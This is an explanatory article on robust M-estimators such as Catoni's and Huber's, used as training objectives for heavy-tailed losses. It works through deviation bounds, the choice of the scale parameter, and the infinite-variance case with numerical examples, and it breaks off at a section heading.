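# Robust M-estimators as training objectives for heavy-tailed losses

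## Average loss, heavy tails and why the sample mean can fail

An M-estimator is an estimate that minimises a sum of penalties, one for each data point. The most familiar example is the sample mean, which minimises the sum of squared distances to the data. Robust M-estimators use penalties that grow more slowly than the square, so a few extreme values cannot pull the estimate far from the rest of the data. They belong to robust statistics, which grew out of work by Tukey and Huber in the 1960s, according to *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination* (2026).

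These estimates matter for machine learning because training usually means minimizing a model's average loss on a sample of data. When a few losses are enormous, that average can be a poor predictor of how the model will do on new data, so some researchers have proposed minimizing a robust estimate of the loss instead.

### What training minimises

A model h takes an input and produces a prediction. A loss function turns the prediction and the correct answer into a number, L(h), which is large when the prediction is bad. For a model that predicts prices, the loss might be the squared difference between the predicted price and the actual one. The risk of h is its expected loss on a new data point,

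R(h) = E[L(h)],

and training aims to make the risk small. Nobody can compute it directly, since that would take complete knowledge of the distribution that produces the data. What people have is a sample of n independent data points from that distribution, and the losses L_1(h), …, L_n(h) of the model on them. Empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, puts the sample mean of these losses in place of the risk and chooses the model ĥ with the smallest value of

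R_n(h) = (1/n) [L_1(h) + … + L_n(h)].

The excess risk is R(ĥ) minus the smallest risk of any model in the class. If the best model in the class has a risk of 1.0 and ERM picks one with a risk of 1.3, the excess risk is 0.3.

The models in a class usually differ only in the values of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A large neural network has billions of them, so ERM cannot try the models one at a time. Gradient descent starts from some setting of the parameters, computes the gradient of R_n (its slope with respect to each parameter), moves the parameters a small step against the gradient, and repeats. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so each data point contributes its own gradient with weight 1/n. Computing this average over a large sample takes a lot of computation, so most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes the gradient at each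 step on a minibatch, a small random subset of the data.

### Heavy tails

The p-th moment of a loss is E[L^p]. The mean is the first moment, and the variance is finite exactly when the second moment is. A loss has heavy tails when its extreme values are frequent enough that only low-order moments are finite. The standard example is the Pareto distribution with minimum u and exponent a, for which

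P(L > x) = (u/x)^a for x ≥ u.

Doubling x divides this probability by 2^a, however large x already is. The p-th moment of the Pareto distribution is finite only when p is smaller than a. With a = 3.5, for example, the mean, variance and third moment are finite, but the fourth moment is infinite. For a above 2, the variance is a·u²/((a − 1)²(a − 2)) (*Quantitative Methods in Finance*, 2026), which grows without bound as a falls to 2. When 1 < a ≤ 2, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. When a ≤ 1, the mean is also infinite, so there is no finite risk to minimise.

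Theoretical work on robust training usually assumes that the loss has finite variance and assumes nothing about higher moments. Fang, Li and Samorodnitsky (2023), in *Empirical Risk Minimization for Losses without Variance*, make the weaker assumption that the loss has a finite moment of some order between 1 and 2.

Insurance claims are a well-documented example of heavy tails. *Robust M-Estimation for Spliced Power-Law Models Under Cusp-Type Non-Regularity* (2026) fits a Pareto upper tail to 2,167 Danish industrial fire claims, some of them above 200 million kroner, and estimates an exponent of 1.69 with a standard error of 0.04. That implies a finite mean and an infinite variance. Actual fire losses are bounded, so the infinite variance is a property of the fitted curve, but in practice the sample variance keeps jumping as new claims arrive. The choice of loss function also affects whether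 the risk is finite. If a model's prediction errors have a Pareto tail with exponent a, their squares have exponent a/2. Errors with the same tail as the Danish claims would have a finite expected absolute value, but their squares would have an exponent of about 0.84, so the risk under squared error would be infinite.

Language models are a looser example. Their training loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. *When Mean CE Fails* (2026) reports that a heavy tail of high-loss tokens dominates the mean, and recommends the median for typical tokens and the 95th percentile for the tail. A minority of tokens can dominate the mean even when the variance is finite, which is probably the case here. If a model's probabilities were accurate, a loss above x, meaning a token given probability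 below e^(−x), would occur with probability at most V·e^(−x), where V is the size of the vocabulary, so every moment of the loss would be finite.

### Contaminated data and noisy gradients

Heavy tails are a different problem from contaminated data, which writers on robustness often have in mind. In Huber's contamination model, (1 − ε)P + εQ, a fraction ε of the data comes from an arbitrary distribution Q, typically because of broken sensors or wrong labels, and the target is the mean of P alone. Under heavy tails, the target is the mean of the whole distribution, extremes included. If a fire costs 200 million kroner, the insurer has to pay the claim, so it belongs in the expected loss. As n grows, the sample mean converges to the right value under heavy tails, provided the mean is finite. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that no estimator does so in general when a constant fraction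 of the data is contaminated.

The difference between heavy tails and contamination affects how one should use an M-estimator. Catoni (2011), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, warns readers not to confuse estimating a mean from heavy-tailed data with robust statistics. In Catoni's method, the cut-off beyond which an observation is discounted depends on the sample size, whereas robust statistics would tie it to the amount of contamination. Catoni's method also discounts far fewer points. The tools do overlap, however. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) treats data with both problems, and *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination* cites a 2025 result by Cherapanamjeri and Lee that an optimal mean estimator for adversarially contaminated data is also optimal for heavy-tailed data.

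A third problem, heavy-tailed gradient noise, affects the optimiser. The noise is the gap between the gradient on a minibatch and the gradient of the full objective. Zhang and Lin (2026), in *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, and Fatkhullin, Hübler and Lan (2026), in *Can SGD Handle Heavy-Tailed Noise?*, model it by bounding only a moment of some order p between 1 and 2, so the variance may be infinite when p is below 2. Extreme losses and extreme gradients need not occur together. With the absolute error |y − wx| and a bounded input x, the gradient with respect to w is x or −x, however large the loss. With the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−ywx)) and labels y = ±1, the gradient can be heavy-tailed even when the loss is not. At w = 0 the loss is log 2 on every example, but the gradient, −yx/2, is as heavy-tailed as x.

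Fatkhullin and colleagues prove that plain SGD reaches the best possible rates on convex problems even when the noise has infinite variance. If every step draws fresh data, this result applies to the risk itself. If SGD makes many passes over a fixed sample, the result applies to R_n, and even a perfect optimiser will only find the minimiser of a misleading average.

### Why mean squared error hides the problem

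The sample mean M of n independent losses with mean μ and variance σ² has mean squared error E[(M − μ)²] = σ²/n, whatever the shape of the distribution. By this measure, heavy-tailed losses are no worse than Gaussian losses with the same variance. Catoni points out that no other estimator has a smaller worst-case mean squared error, so this measure gives little reason to look for an alternative to the sample mean.

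Mean squared error is an average over all the samples one might have drawn, but a person who trains a model has only one sample. In their survey *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) therefore prefer to study deviations. Given a sample size n and a failure probability δ, they look for the smallest t such that the error exceeds t with probability at most δ.

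For the sample mean, Chebyshev's inequality gives an answer that needs only the variance:

P(|M − μ| ≥ t) ≤ σ²/(n·t²).

The reasoning takes one line. If errors of size t or more were likelier than that, they alone would push the mean squared error above σ²/n. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|M − μ| ≤ σ/√(nδ).

Chebyshev's bound is loose for many textbook distributions but almost exact for some. Suppose a variable equals 707 with probability 0.000001, −707 with probability 0.000001, and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 707² × 0.000002, or 1 after rounding. In a sample of n = 1000, every value is 0 with probability about 0.998, and the sample mean is then exactly right. With probability about 0.002, the sample contains an extreme value, almost always just one, and the sample mean is off by 707/1000 = 0.707.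 Chebyshev's bound on the probability of an error of at least 0.707 is 1/(1000 × 0.5) = 0.002, about the same as the actual probability.

The mean squared error is 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001, the same σ²/n that Gaussian data would give, but all of it comes from one sample in five hundred. The same construction works for any error t, with values at ±nt that have total probability σ²/(n²t²). Catoni proves that for every δ up to 1/e (about 0.37) a distribution of this kind comes within a factor of (1 − eδ/n)^((n−1)/2) of Chebyshev's bound. For the numbers above, that factor is 0.997.

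The sample mean is much more accurate on Gaussian data. Its error exceeds σ√(2·log(2/δ)/n) with probability at most δ, so the bound grows only as the square root of log(2/δ) as δ shrinks. The table compares the worst case for a finite variance with the exact Gaussian value, for n = 1000 and σ = 1. The worst-case distribution is different in each row.

| Failure probability δ | Error bound, any distribution with variance 1 | Error for Gaussian data |
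|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.062 |
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.081 |
| 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.098 |
| 0.0001 | 3.2 | 0.12 |
| 0.000001 | 32 | 0.15 |

The Gaussian column is close to the best possible. Lugosi and Mendelson show that for every estimator there is a distribution with variance σ² on which its error exceeds σ√(log(1/δ)/n) with probability at least δ, provided δ is not exponentially small in n. Some estimators, including Catoni's M-estimator, match this order assuming only finite variance.

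The ±707 variable is somewhat contrived. It is bounded, so all its moments are finite, though its fourth moment is about 500,000, compared with 3 for a standard Gaussian. The problem also fades if the distribution stays fixed while the sample grows. Ten million draws would include about twenty extreme values, and the sample mean would start to behave as the central limit theorem predicts. Catoni suggests that this is one reason the weakness went unnoticed for so long. If the fourth moment is under control, the sample mean does roughly as well as on Gaussian data until δ falls to about 1/n, after which the tail dominates the error. Robust estimators can still help on milder distributions. On mixtures of two or three Gaussians, with samples of 100 to 2000, Catoni's estimators narrowed confidence intervals by more than 25 percent.

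### Why training makes it worse

Training involves comparing many models, and one misleading average can determine which one is chosen, so δ sometimes has to be smaller than 5 percent. If it never did, the gap between 0.14 and 0.062 would hardly justify a new way of training.

Let h* be the model with the smallest risk. The excess risk of ERM splits into three differences:

R(ĥ) − R(h*) = [R(ĥ) − R_n(ĥ)] + [R_n(ĥ) − R_n(h*)] + [R_n(h*) − R(h*)].

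The middle bracket is zero or negative because ĥ has the smallest average loss. The other two are errors of sample means. The excess risk is therefore at most twice the largest error in any model's average loss. *Empirical Risk Minimization for Heavy-Tailed Losses* (Brownlees, Joly and Lugosi, 2015) starts from this bound.

The simplest way to keep the largest error among N averages small with probability 1 − δ is to allow each average a failure probability of δ/N. With N = 1000 models, n = 1000, σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, Chebyshev's bound on each error is 4.5, while the Gaussian formula gives 0.15. Catoni considers choosing 10 variables out of 100, which allows about 1.7 × 10^13 combinations. With the same n, σ and δ, Chebyshev's bound is then about 580,000, while the Gaussian formula gives 0.26.

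These figures overstate the danger, since similar models make similar errors and a finer analysis can exploit that. ERM can also work with heavy tails under some conditions on the model class. But it can still choose the wrong model, even when there are only two. Suppose model A has a loss of 1 on ordinary data points and 1000 on one point in a million, so its risk is about 1.001. Model B has a loss of 1.5 on everything. About one in every thousand samples of 1000 points contains A's bad point. In such a sample, A's average loss is about 2, so ERM chooses B and the excess risk is about 0.5. An estimate that limited the influence of any single value could have kept A ahead.

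Rare extreme losses can also make a bad model look good, and robust estimators help less with this error. Suppose model C has a loss of 0.9 on ordinary points and 1000 on one point in 2000, so its risk is about 1.4. In 61 percent of samples of 1000, the bad point never appears, and C beats A with an average loss of 0.9. No estimator can account for a loss that is absent from the sample. When the bad point does appear, the plain average correctly penalizes C, but an estimator that discounted the point too heavily would still choose C.

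## How an M-estimator limits the effect of extreme losses

An M-estimator limits how far a single loss can move the estimate. The user chooses a penalty function ρ, which sets how the penalty grows with the distance between a loss and the estimate, and a scale b, which sets how large that distance must be to count as far.

Take one model h and write L_1, …, L_n for its losses. The M-estimate of their location, θ̂, is the value of θ that minimises

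ρ((L_1 − θ)/b) + … + ρ((L_n − θ)/b).

The scale b is a positive number in the same units as the losses. In the description of Holland (2023), in *Robust variance-regularized risk minimization with concomitant scaling*, a suitable ρ is roughly quadratic near zero and grows more slowly than a square far from it. If ρ is convex and differentiable, the minimum lies where the derivative of the sum is zero. Writing ψ for the derivative of ρ, that condition is

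ψ((L_1 − θ̂)/b) + … + ψ((L_n − θ̂)/b) = 0.

Each loss pulls the estimate towards itself with a strength given by ψ, which statisticians call the influence function. The estimate θ̂ is the value of θ at which the pulls cancel. If ψ never decreases, the sum of the pulls never increases as θ rises, so θ̂ can be found by bisection, which tries a value of θ, checks the sign of the sum, and moves up or down accordingly.

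With ρ(x) = x²/2, the pull is ψ(x) = x, so the pulls from losses above and below θ balance only at the sample mean, and a loss a thousand times further from θ pulls a thousand times harder. With ρ(x) = |x|, every loss above θ pulls with strength 1 and every loss below it with strength −1, so the pulls balance at the median, where as many losses lie above as below. Huber's estimator, from 1964, combines the two. Its penalty is x²/2 when x is between −1 and 1 and |x| − 1/2 beyond that, so ψ(x) equals x in the middle and stays at 1 or −1 outside. The pull of a loss therefore grows with its distance from θ up to b and is constant beyond that.

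### A worked example

Suppose a model has nine losses of 1 and one loss of 101. The mean is 11, which describes none of them. Now use Huber's ψ with b = 5. If θ is a little above 1, each of the nine small losses pulls down with strength (θ − 1)/5, and the large one pulls up with its maximum strength of 1. The pulls balance when

9(θ − 1)/5 = 1,

so θ̂ = 1 + 5/9, or about 1.56. If the largest loss were 1001 instead of 101, the mean would rise to 101, but θ̂ would still be 1.56, because the large loss was already pulling as hard as it could. It still has some effect, since without it the estimate would be exactly 1.

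The estimate depends heavily on the scale b. For b up to 90, it equals 1 + b/9, so it approaches the median, 1, as b shrinks towards 0 and reaches the mean, 11, at b = 90. It stays at 11 for every larger b, because no loss is then far enough from the estimate to hit the limit.

Whether 1.56 or 11 is the better estimate of the risk depends on how often a loss of 101 occurs, which cannot be determined from ten losses. If one loss in a million is 101, the risk is about 1.0001 and 1.56 is much closer. If one loss in ten is 101, the risk is 11 and the M-estimate is far too low. A small b limits the error in the first case but causes the error in the second, so any theory of M-estimators for heavy tails is largely about how to choose b.

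An M-estimator measures each loss's distance from the estimate θ, which itself adapts to the data, so adding 100 to every loss raises the estimate by exactly 100. A simpler remedy, the truncated mean, discards every loss whose absolute value exceeds a cut-off and averages the rest. Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, point out that the truncated mean is centred arbitrarily on zero, so adding the same constant to every loss can change the result by a different amount.

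When ψ has flat ends, the estimating equation can have more than one solution. With five losses of 0, five of 100 and b = 5, the pulls cancel at every θ between 5 and 95, much as any point between the two middle values can serve as the median of an even number of observations.

### Catoni's condition on ψ

Huber's ψ is one of many functions that limit the pull of distant values. Catoni proves a deviation bound for every non-decreasing ψ that satisfies

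−log(1 − x + x²/2) ≤ ψ(x) ≤ log(1 + x + x²/2) for all x.

The two limits are compatible because (1 + x + x²/2)(1 − x + x²/2) = 1 + x⁴/4, which is never below 1. The gap between them, log(1 + x⁴/4), is tiny near zero, where both limits are close to x, so every admissible ψ treats ordinary losses almost exactly as the sample mean does. The gap becomes substantial only when |x| is around 1 or more, meaning for losses at least about b away from the centre.

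The widest admissible ψ follows the upper limit for positive x and the lower limit for negative x:

ψ(x) = log(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0, and ψ(x) = −log(1 − x + x²/2) for x < 0.

The narrowest function follows the inner limits for x between −1 and 1, and is constant beyond them, at log 2 ≈ 0.69 above 1 and −0.69 below −1. The table shows the pull of a loss at distances of 1, 10 and 1000 times b.

| Influence function | Distance b | Distance 10b | Distance 1000b |
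|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 1 | 10 | 1000 |
| Huber | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Catoni, narrowest | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Catoni, widest | 0.92 | 4.1 | 13 |

With the widest choice of influence function, the pull of an extreme loss has no cap, but it grows only logarithmically, which is slow enough for the proof to work. Catoni suggests this choice for people who want to stabilise the sample mean while changing it as little as possible, which is reasonable because the sample mean is optimal for Gaussian data.

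Huber's ψ does not quite satisfy the condition, because log(1 + x + x²/2) is slightly less than x for positive x. Holland uses a looser condition, with x² in place of x²/2, which Huber's ψ satisfies. The argument below then holds with a leading constant of 2 instead of √2.

### Why the estimate lands close to the mean

Let μ be the mean of the loss distribution, which is the risk of the model, and let v be its variance. The proof assumes independent losses, a finite v and nothing else about the tails. It works with the average pull, rescaled into units of loss:

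r(θ) = (b/n) [ψ((L_1 − θ)/b) + … + ψ((L_n − θ)/b)].

If ψ(x) were x, r(θ) would be the sample mean minus θ. In general, r(θ) is a robust estimate of μ − θ. It never increases as θ increases, and it crosses zero at θ̂. Proving that r(θ₊) is negative for some number θ₊ therefore proves that θ̂ is below θ₊.

**Exponential moments.** Apply the exponential function to the upper half of Catoni's condition, with x = (L − θ)/b. The logarithm disappears:

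exp(ψ((L − θ)/b)) ≤ 1 + (L − θ)/b + (L − θ)²/(2b²).

The right-hand side involves only the loss and its square, so its expectation is finite whenever the variance is, and equals 1 + (μ − θ)/b + [v + (μ − θ)²]/(2b²). The condition has a logarithmic form because the left-hand side must also have a finite expectation. With ψ(x) = x, the left-hand side would be the exponential of the loss itself, whose expectation is infinite for a Pareto tail. For distributions with only a finite variance, exp(ψ(x)) can grow no faster than x², so ψ can grow no faster than a logarithm.

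The losses are independent, so the expectation of the product of n such terms is the product of their expectations. Together with the inequality 1 + y ≤ exp(y), this gives

E[exp(n·r(θ)/b)] ≤ exp(n(μ − θ)/b + n[v + (μ − θ)²]/(2b²)).

**Two quadratic bounds.** Markov's inequality states that a positive random variable exceeds 1/δ times its expectation with probability at most δ. Apply it to the left-hand side, take logarithms and multiply by b/n. For any θ fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

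r(θ) < (μ − θ) + [v + (μ − θ)²]/(2b) + b·log(1/δ)/n.

The lower half of Catoni's condition gives the mirror image, also with probability at least 1 − δ:

r(θ) > (μ − θ) − [v + (μ − θ)²]/(2b) − b·log(1/δ)/n.

The first upper bound is a quadratic function of θ that is positive at θ = μ. As θ rises above μ, the term μ − θ lowers the bound, which reaches zero if v/b² + 2·log(1/δ)/n ≤ 1. Let θ₊ be the first point where it does. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, r(θ₊) is negative and so θ̂ < θ₊. The second bound gives θ̂ > θ₋ with the same probability, where θ₋ is as far below μ as θ₊ is above it. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, both inequalities hold and θ̂ lies between θ₋ and θ₊.

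Because ψ is monotone, controlling r(θ) at two fixed points also controls it between them, so the argument doesn't need to control r at every θ simultaneously.

### Bias against fluctuation

The distance d from μ to θ₊ satisfies d = (v + d²)/(2b) + b·log(1/δ)/n. When d is small compared with the standard deviation, the d² hardly matters, and the error bound is approximately

v/(2b) + b·log(1/δ)/n.

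The first term limits the bias. It is the price of discounting extreme losses that really do belong in the mean, and for a fixed b it stays the same however much data arrives. The second term limits the random fluctuation, which grows with b because a larger b lets each loss pull the estimate further. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, at

b = √(nv/(2·log(1/δ))),

where it comes to √(2v·log(1/δ)/n). If one keeps the d², the exact bound is √(2v·log(1/δ)/(n − 2·log(1/δ))), with a slightly larger b.

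For n = 1000, v = 1 and δ = 0.001, the best b is about 8.5, and the error is below 0.118 with probability at least 0.998. At the same total failure probability of 0.002, the sample mean's worst-case error is 0.707, and its error on Gaussian data is 0.098. The next table gives the bound at other scales.

| b | Bias term | Fluctuation term | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.014 | 0.28 |
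| 4 | 0.125 | 0.028 | 0.16 |
| 8.5 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.12 |
| 17 | 0.029 | 0.117 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.010 | 0.345 | 0.36 |

Doubling or halving b from its optimal value makes the bound only about 25 percent worse, so a rough estimate of the variance is enough to choose b.

The ±707 variable from the previous section has a true mean of 0 and takes an extreme value about once in 500 draws. In a sample with one value of 707 and 999 zeros, the sample mean is 0.707. With b = 8.57, Catoni's widest ψ gives an estimate of 0.070 and the narrowest gives 0.006.

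How much room is left for improvement? Almost none, if a finite variance is all one knows. The constant √2 in the bound is the Gaussian constant, and the class of distributions with variance at most v includes the Gaussian. A stronger result comes from van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis*. They fix an error margin Δ and look for the estimator whose probability of exceeding it, on either side, falls fastest as n grows. For distributions with variance at most v, they construct an M-estimator for which that probability is at most exp(−nr), where

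r = ½·log(1 + Δ²/v),

and they prove that no estimator of any kind has a faster exponential rate. The proof of the second half takes two distributions, one with mean Δ and one with mean −Δ, that are as hard as possible to tell apart. An estimator that was rarely wrong by more than Δ would also be a good test for deciding which of the two had produced the data, and there is a limit to how good such a test can be.

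For n = 1000, v = 1 and δ = 0.001, van Parys and Zwart's formula gives a margin of 0.1179, compared with 0.1184 for Catoni's bound. The practical gain is negligible, but their paper also explains where Catoni's condition comes from. Catoni assumed the two logarithmic limits, whereas van Parys and Zwart search over all non-decreasing ψ for the best guaranteed rate. This search reduces to a convex problem with two unknowns, and the best ψ lies between two logarithmic curves of the same general shape as Catoni's.

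### A different aim from Huber's

Huber's estimator and Catoni's solve the same kind of equation, but Huber designed his for contaminated data and Catoni designed his for heavy tails, so they use very different values of b. The usual rule for Huber's estimator is b = 1.345σ, which does not depend on the sample size n. *Tuning free Catoni type joint robust estimation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the number 1.345 comes from requiring 95 percent efficiency on Gaussian data, meaning the estimate's variance is about 5 percent higher than the sample mean's.

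With a threshold of b = 1.345σ, about 18 percent of Gaussian observations lie more than b from the mean. Catoni's b grows with the square root of the sample size n, so by Chebyshev's inequality the expected number of observations more than b from the mean is at most 2·log(1/δ). For δ = 0.001, this bound is about 14 observations for any n.

The fixed threshold does not bias the estimate when the distribution is symmetric, because the discounts on the two sides cancel. But losses are rarely symmetric. They usually have a minimum of zero and a long upper tail, so an M-estimate tends to fall below the mean. *Berry-Esseen Bounds and Moderate Deviations for Catoni-Type Robust Estimation* notes that the bias of Catoni-type estimators becomes apparent when the distribution is not symmetric.

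Suppose losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. With Huber's ψ and b = 1.345, the estimate converges to about 0.893 as the sample grows. More data does not remove this bias of about 11 percent, which at n = 1000 is already more than three times the sample mean's standard error of 0.032. With b = 8.5, the estimate converges to a value above 0.9999. The bias is then far smaller than its upper limit of v/(2b) = 0.059, because that limit must hold for every distribution with variance 1, and the exponential distribution is milder than the worst of them.

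A fixed threshold is therefore unsuitable for estimating the expected loss, but a growing threshold is vulnerable to contamination. Suppose 1 percent of the data are arbitrarily large garbage values and the rest have standard deviation 1. With Catoni's narrowest ψ, the garbage shifts the estimate by about 0.01 × b × 0.69. This error grows with the sample size, from 0.06 at n = 1000, where b is 8.5, to 0.6 at n = 100,000, where b is 85. With Huber's ψ, b = 1.345 and Gaussian clean data, the shift stays near 0.017 at every sample size.

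If a person expects both problems and can bound the contaminated fraction by η, a compromise is to cap b at about √(v/η). At that cap, the bias of order v/b and the shift of order ηb are both of order √(vη). According to *All-Purpose Mean Estimation over R*, an error of that order is the best possible for distributions with finite variance.

### Choosing b without knowing the variance

The recommended b depends on δ and on the variance v of the losses, which is unknown in practice. If an upper bound V on the variance is available, the theorem holds with V in place of v, but the error bound is wider. Underestimating the variance is more dangerous because it can reverse the ranking of two models. Model C in the previous section had a loss of 0.9 on ordinary points and 1000 on one point in 2000, so its risk is about 1.4 and its variance about 499. With an assumed variance of 1 and b = 8.57,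 the estimate under the widest ψ settles near 0.94, and C looks better than a model with a constant loss of 1. With b = 191, the value suited to a variance of 499, the estimate settles near 1.19, which is still too low but ranks the two models correctly.

The variance can be estimated from the same sample, but heavy tails affect the sample variance even more than the mean because it averages squared deviations. Li and colleagues tested this on samples of 500 from a skewed t-distribution with 2.1 degrees of freedom, whose variance is barely finite. Over 1000 repetitions, the mean absolute error was 0.128 for the sample mean, 0.116 for Catoni's estimator with the true variance and 0.121 with the sample variance, so using the sample variance lost some of the improvement. On Gaussian data, all the methods had the same mean absolute error, 0.0356. The differences between methods are larger in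 the worst few percent of samples, which the estimator is designed to handle, than they are on average.

Catoni shows that Lepski's method can adapt an M-estimator to an unknown variance without estimating it. The method starts with a list of candidate values V for the variance, each about 10 percent larger than the last. For each candidate, it computes the M-estimate with b tuned to V, along with the interval around it that would be valid if V were an upper bound on the variance. It divides the total failure probability among the candidates so that all the valid intervals hold at once. Smaller values of V give narrower intervals, which may be wrong if V is below the true variance. Starting with the widest interval, the method intersects it with successively narrower ones and stops just before the intersection would become empty. The estimate is the midpoint of the remaining interval.

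With high probability, all the intervals with V ≥ v contain μ, so the procedure cannot stop before it reaches the true variance v. The intersection at that stage contains both μ and the final midpoint, so the error is at most the full width of the interval for the true variance. The error bound is therefore about twice the bound for a known variance, with a further increase because the guarantee must cover many candidates. Suppose we know the standard deviation only to within a factor of 100 of some guess, which takes 191 candidates. With n = 1000, v = 1 and δ = 0.001, Catoni's formula gives a bound of 0.33. That is nearly three times the 0.118 for a known variance, but less than half of the sample mean's 0.707.

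The 0.33 bound can't be computed in practice because it scales with the unknown standard deviation, so the estimate, though good, has no error bar. To get one, Catoni assumes a known limit on the kurtosis (the fourth central moment divided by v²), which allows the variance to be estimated reliably. This is a strong assumption for heavy-tailed losses, whose fourth moment may be infinite.

**Sun's joint estimate.** A more convenient method for machine learning, proposed by Sun, finds θ and b in a single minimisation. In Holland's restatement, one minimises over both θ and b > 0 the function

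βb + (b/n) [ρ((L_1 − θ)/b) + … + ρ((L_n − θ)/b)], with ρ(x) = √(x² + 1) − 1,

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the user sets. This ρ is a smooth version of Huber's penalty. The function is convex in θ and b together, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

The term βb is there to stop b from running away. For a loss at distance D from θ, the quantity b·ρ(D/b) equals √(D² + b²) − b, which shrinks towards zero as b grows. Without a charge for large b, the minimisation would push b to infinity and return the sample mean. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero shows how the method picks its scale. Writing u_i for (L_i − θ)/b, the condition is that the average of

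1 − 1/√(1 + u_i²)

over the sample equals β. For an ordinary loss this quantity is close to u_i²/2, so if there are no extreme values, b² comes out near the sample variance divided by 2β. For an extreme loss it is close to 1 and can never exceed 1, however large the loss. One enormous value can therefore add at most 1/n to the average, whereas it can inflate the sample variance without limit.

β should be of the order log(1/δ)/n to give a b of the order √(nv/log(1/δ)), as the theory recommends. The user still has to choose β, but that choice no longer depends on the variance. Holland reports that, under regularity conditions, Sun's estimate of the mean has nearly optimal deviations, up to polylogarithmic factors. The resulting b does not estimate the spread accurately, because a finite second moment is too weak an assumption for reliable variance estimation. A rough value of b is good enough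 because the minimum in the table of scales is flat.

Li and colleagues also estimate location and scale together, but with two coupled equations, a Catoni-type equation for θ and another for the variance. In the t-distribution experiment above, their method had an average error of 0.115, slightly lower than Catoni's estimator with the true variance. They suggest that a scale estimated from the sample adapts to the extreme values in that sample. Their guarantee, unlike Sun's, requires a finite moment of some order above 2. The two equations are not the gradient of any function, so there is no single quantity to minimise. This is not a problem when estimating one mean, but it makes the method harder to use in a training objective.

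Unlike Catoni's estimator, median of means does not require knowing the variance, but its proven error bound is about four times as wide. Lee and Valiant (2022) brought the constant in the bound back down to √2, also without knowing the variance. They used a weighted trimmed mean whose total trimming is fixed in advance at log(1/δ)/3 data points, or 2.3 points for δ = 0.001. Van Parys and Zwart note that the constant in the Lee–Valiant guarantee approaches √2 only asymptotically, whereas Catoni's guarantee is explicit for every n above 2·log(1/δ).

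### The dependence on δ

Tuning to the failure probability δ means that someone who wants a 99 percent guarantee and someone who wants a 99.9999 percent guarantee should compute different estimates from the same data. Catoni offers a version that avoids this by setting b = √(nv/2), which depends only on n and v. With n = 1000 and v = 1, b is about 22. The error bound is then 0.18 for δ = 0.001, compared with 0.118 for the tuned estimator, and 0.33 for δ = 0.000001, compared with 0.17. This bound grows linearly with log(1/δ) instead of with its square root, but at δ = 0.000001 it is still far below the sample mean's worst-case error of 22.

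Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Lugosi and Mendelson prove that for any constant C ≥ 50 there are two failure probabilities such that no single estimator has an error of at most C√(v·log(2/δ)/n) at both of them for all distributions with finite variance. The proof compares two samples of n Poisson counts, one with an expected total of 1 and the other with a larger expected total c. Among samples whose total is exactly c, the counts have the same distribution in both cases, so the estimator's output does too. In the second case a total of c is not unusual, so an estimator that is accurate at the larger failure probability must usually return a value near c/n for such samples. In the first case a total of c is very rare but still more likely than the smaller failure probability, and a value near c/n is then far from the true mean of 1/n.

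Lugosi and Mendelson mention that a single estimator can work for a wide range of δ if upper and lower bounds on the variance are known, and that a finite third moment is enough for median of means to do so.

### When the variance is infinite

If v is infinite, so is the bias term v/(2b), and the bound above gives no information. This would happen with the Danish fire claims in the previous section, which have a fitted tail exponent of 1.69. *A generalized Catoni's M-estimator under finite α-th moment assumption* adapts the method to this case by replacing the x²/2 in both logarithms of the condition with |x|^p/p, where p is between 1 and 2 and the p-th moment is finite. The paper calls this exponent α. For the Danish claims, p could be anything below 1.69.

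Fang and colleagues work out how small the coefficient of |x|^p can be before the lower limit rises above the upper one and no ψ fits between them. The answer is

C_p = ((p − 1)/p)^(p/2) · ((2 − p)/(p − 1))^((2 − p)/2).

At p = 1.5 this coefficient is 0.44, whereas 1/p is 0.67. As p approaches 2, the coefficient approaches Catoni's 1/2. Van Parys and Zwart prove that the error bound obtained with this coefficient has the best possible leading constant as δ approaches 0.

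The trade-off has the same structure as before. Let m be the p-th central moment, E[|L − μ|^p]. The bias is of order m/b^(p−1) and the fluctuation is still of order b·log(1/δ)/n. Balancing them gives a b of order (nm/log(1/δ))^(1/p) and an error of order

m^(1/p) · (log(1/δ)/n)^((p−1)/p).

With p = 2, this is the usual square-root rate. With p = 1.5, the exponent is 1/3, so halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of four. Lugosi and Mendelson give a matching lower bound for all estimators, so no choice of ψ can improve on this rate. Bubeck and colleagues give a bound for the sample mean that shrinks with n at the same rate but grows as (1/δ)^(1/p) as the failure probability δ falls. The advantage of the robust estimate is again in how its error bound depends on δ.

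The user now has to know or guess both p and m. If the guess for p is above the true tail exponent, m is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds, while a guess well below it gives a slower rate than necessary. Median of means avoids this problem too, since it only requires choosing the number of blocks, which depends only on δ.

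## Training on a robust estimate of the risk, compared with ordinary training

ERM estimates each model's risk by its average loss and chooses the model with the smallest average. Brownlees and colleagues replace the average with the M-location θ̂(h) of model h's n losses, using the widest of Catoni's influence functions and the same scale b for every model. They then choose the model h̃ with the smallest θ̂(h).

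Catoni's bound guarantees that θ̂(h) is close to R(h) for one model h fixed in advance. This is not enough for training, because h̃ depends on the data, and a search through many models tends to find ones whose risk is underestimated on the sample.

### From one model to a list of models

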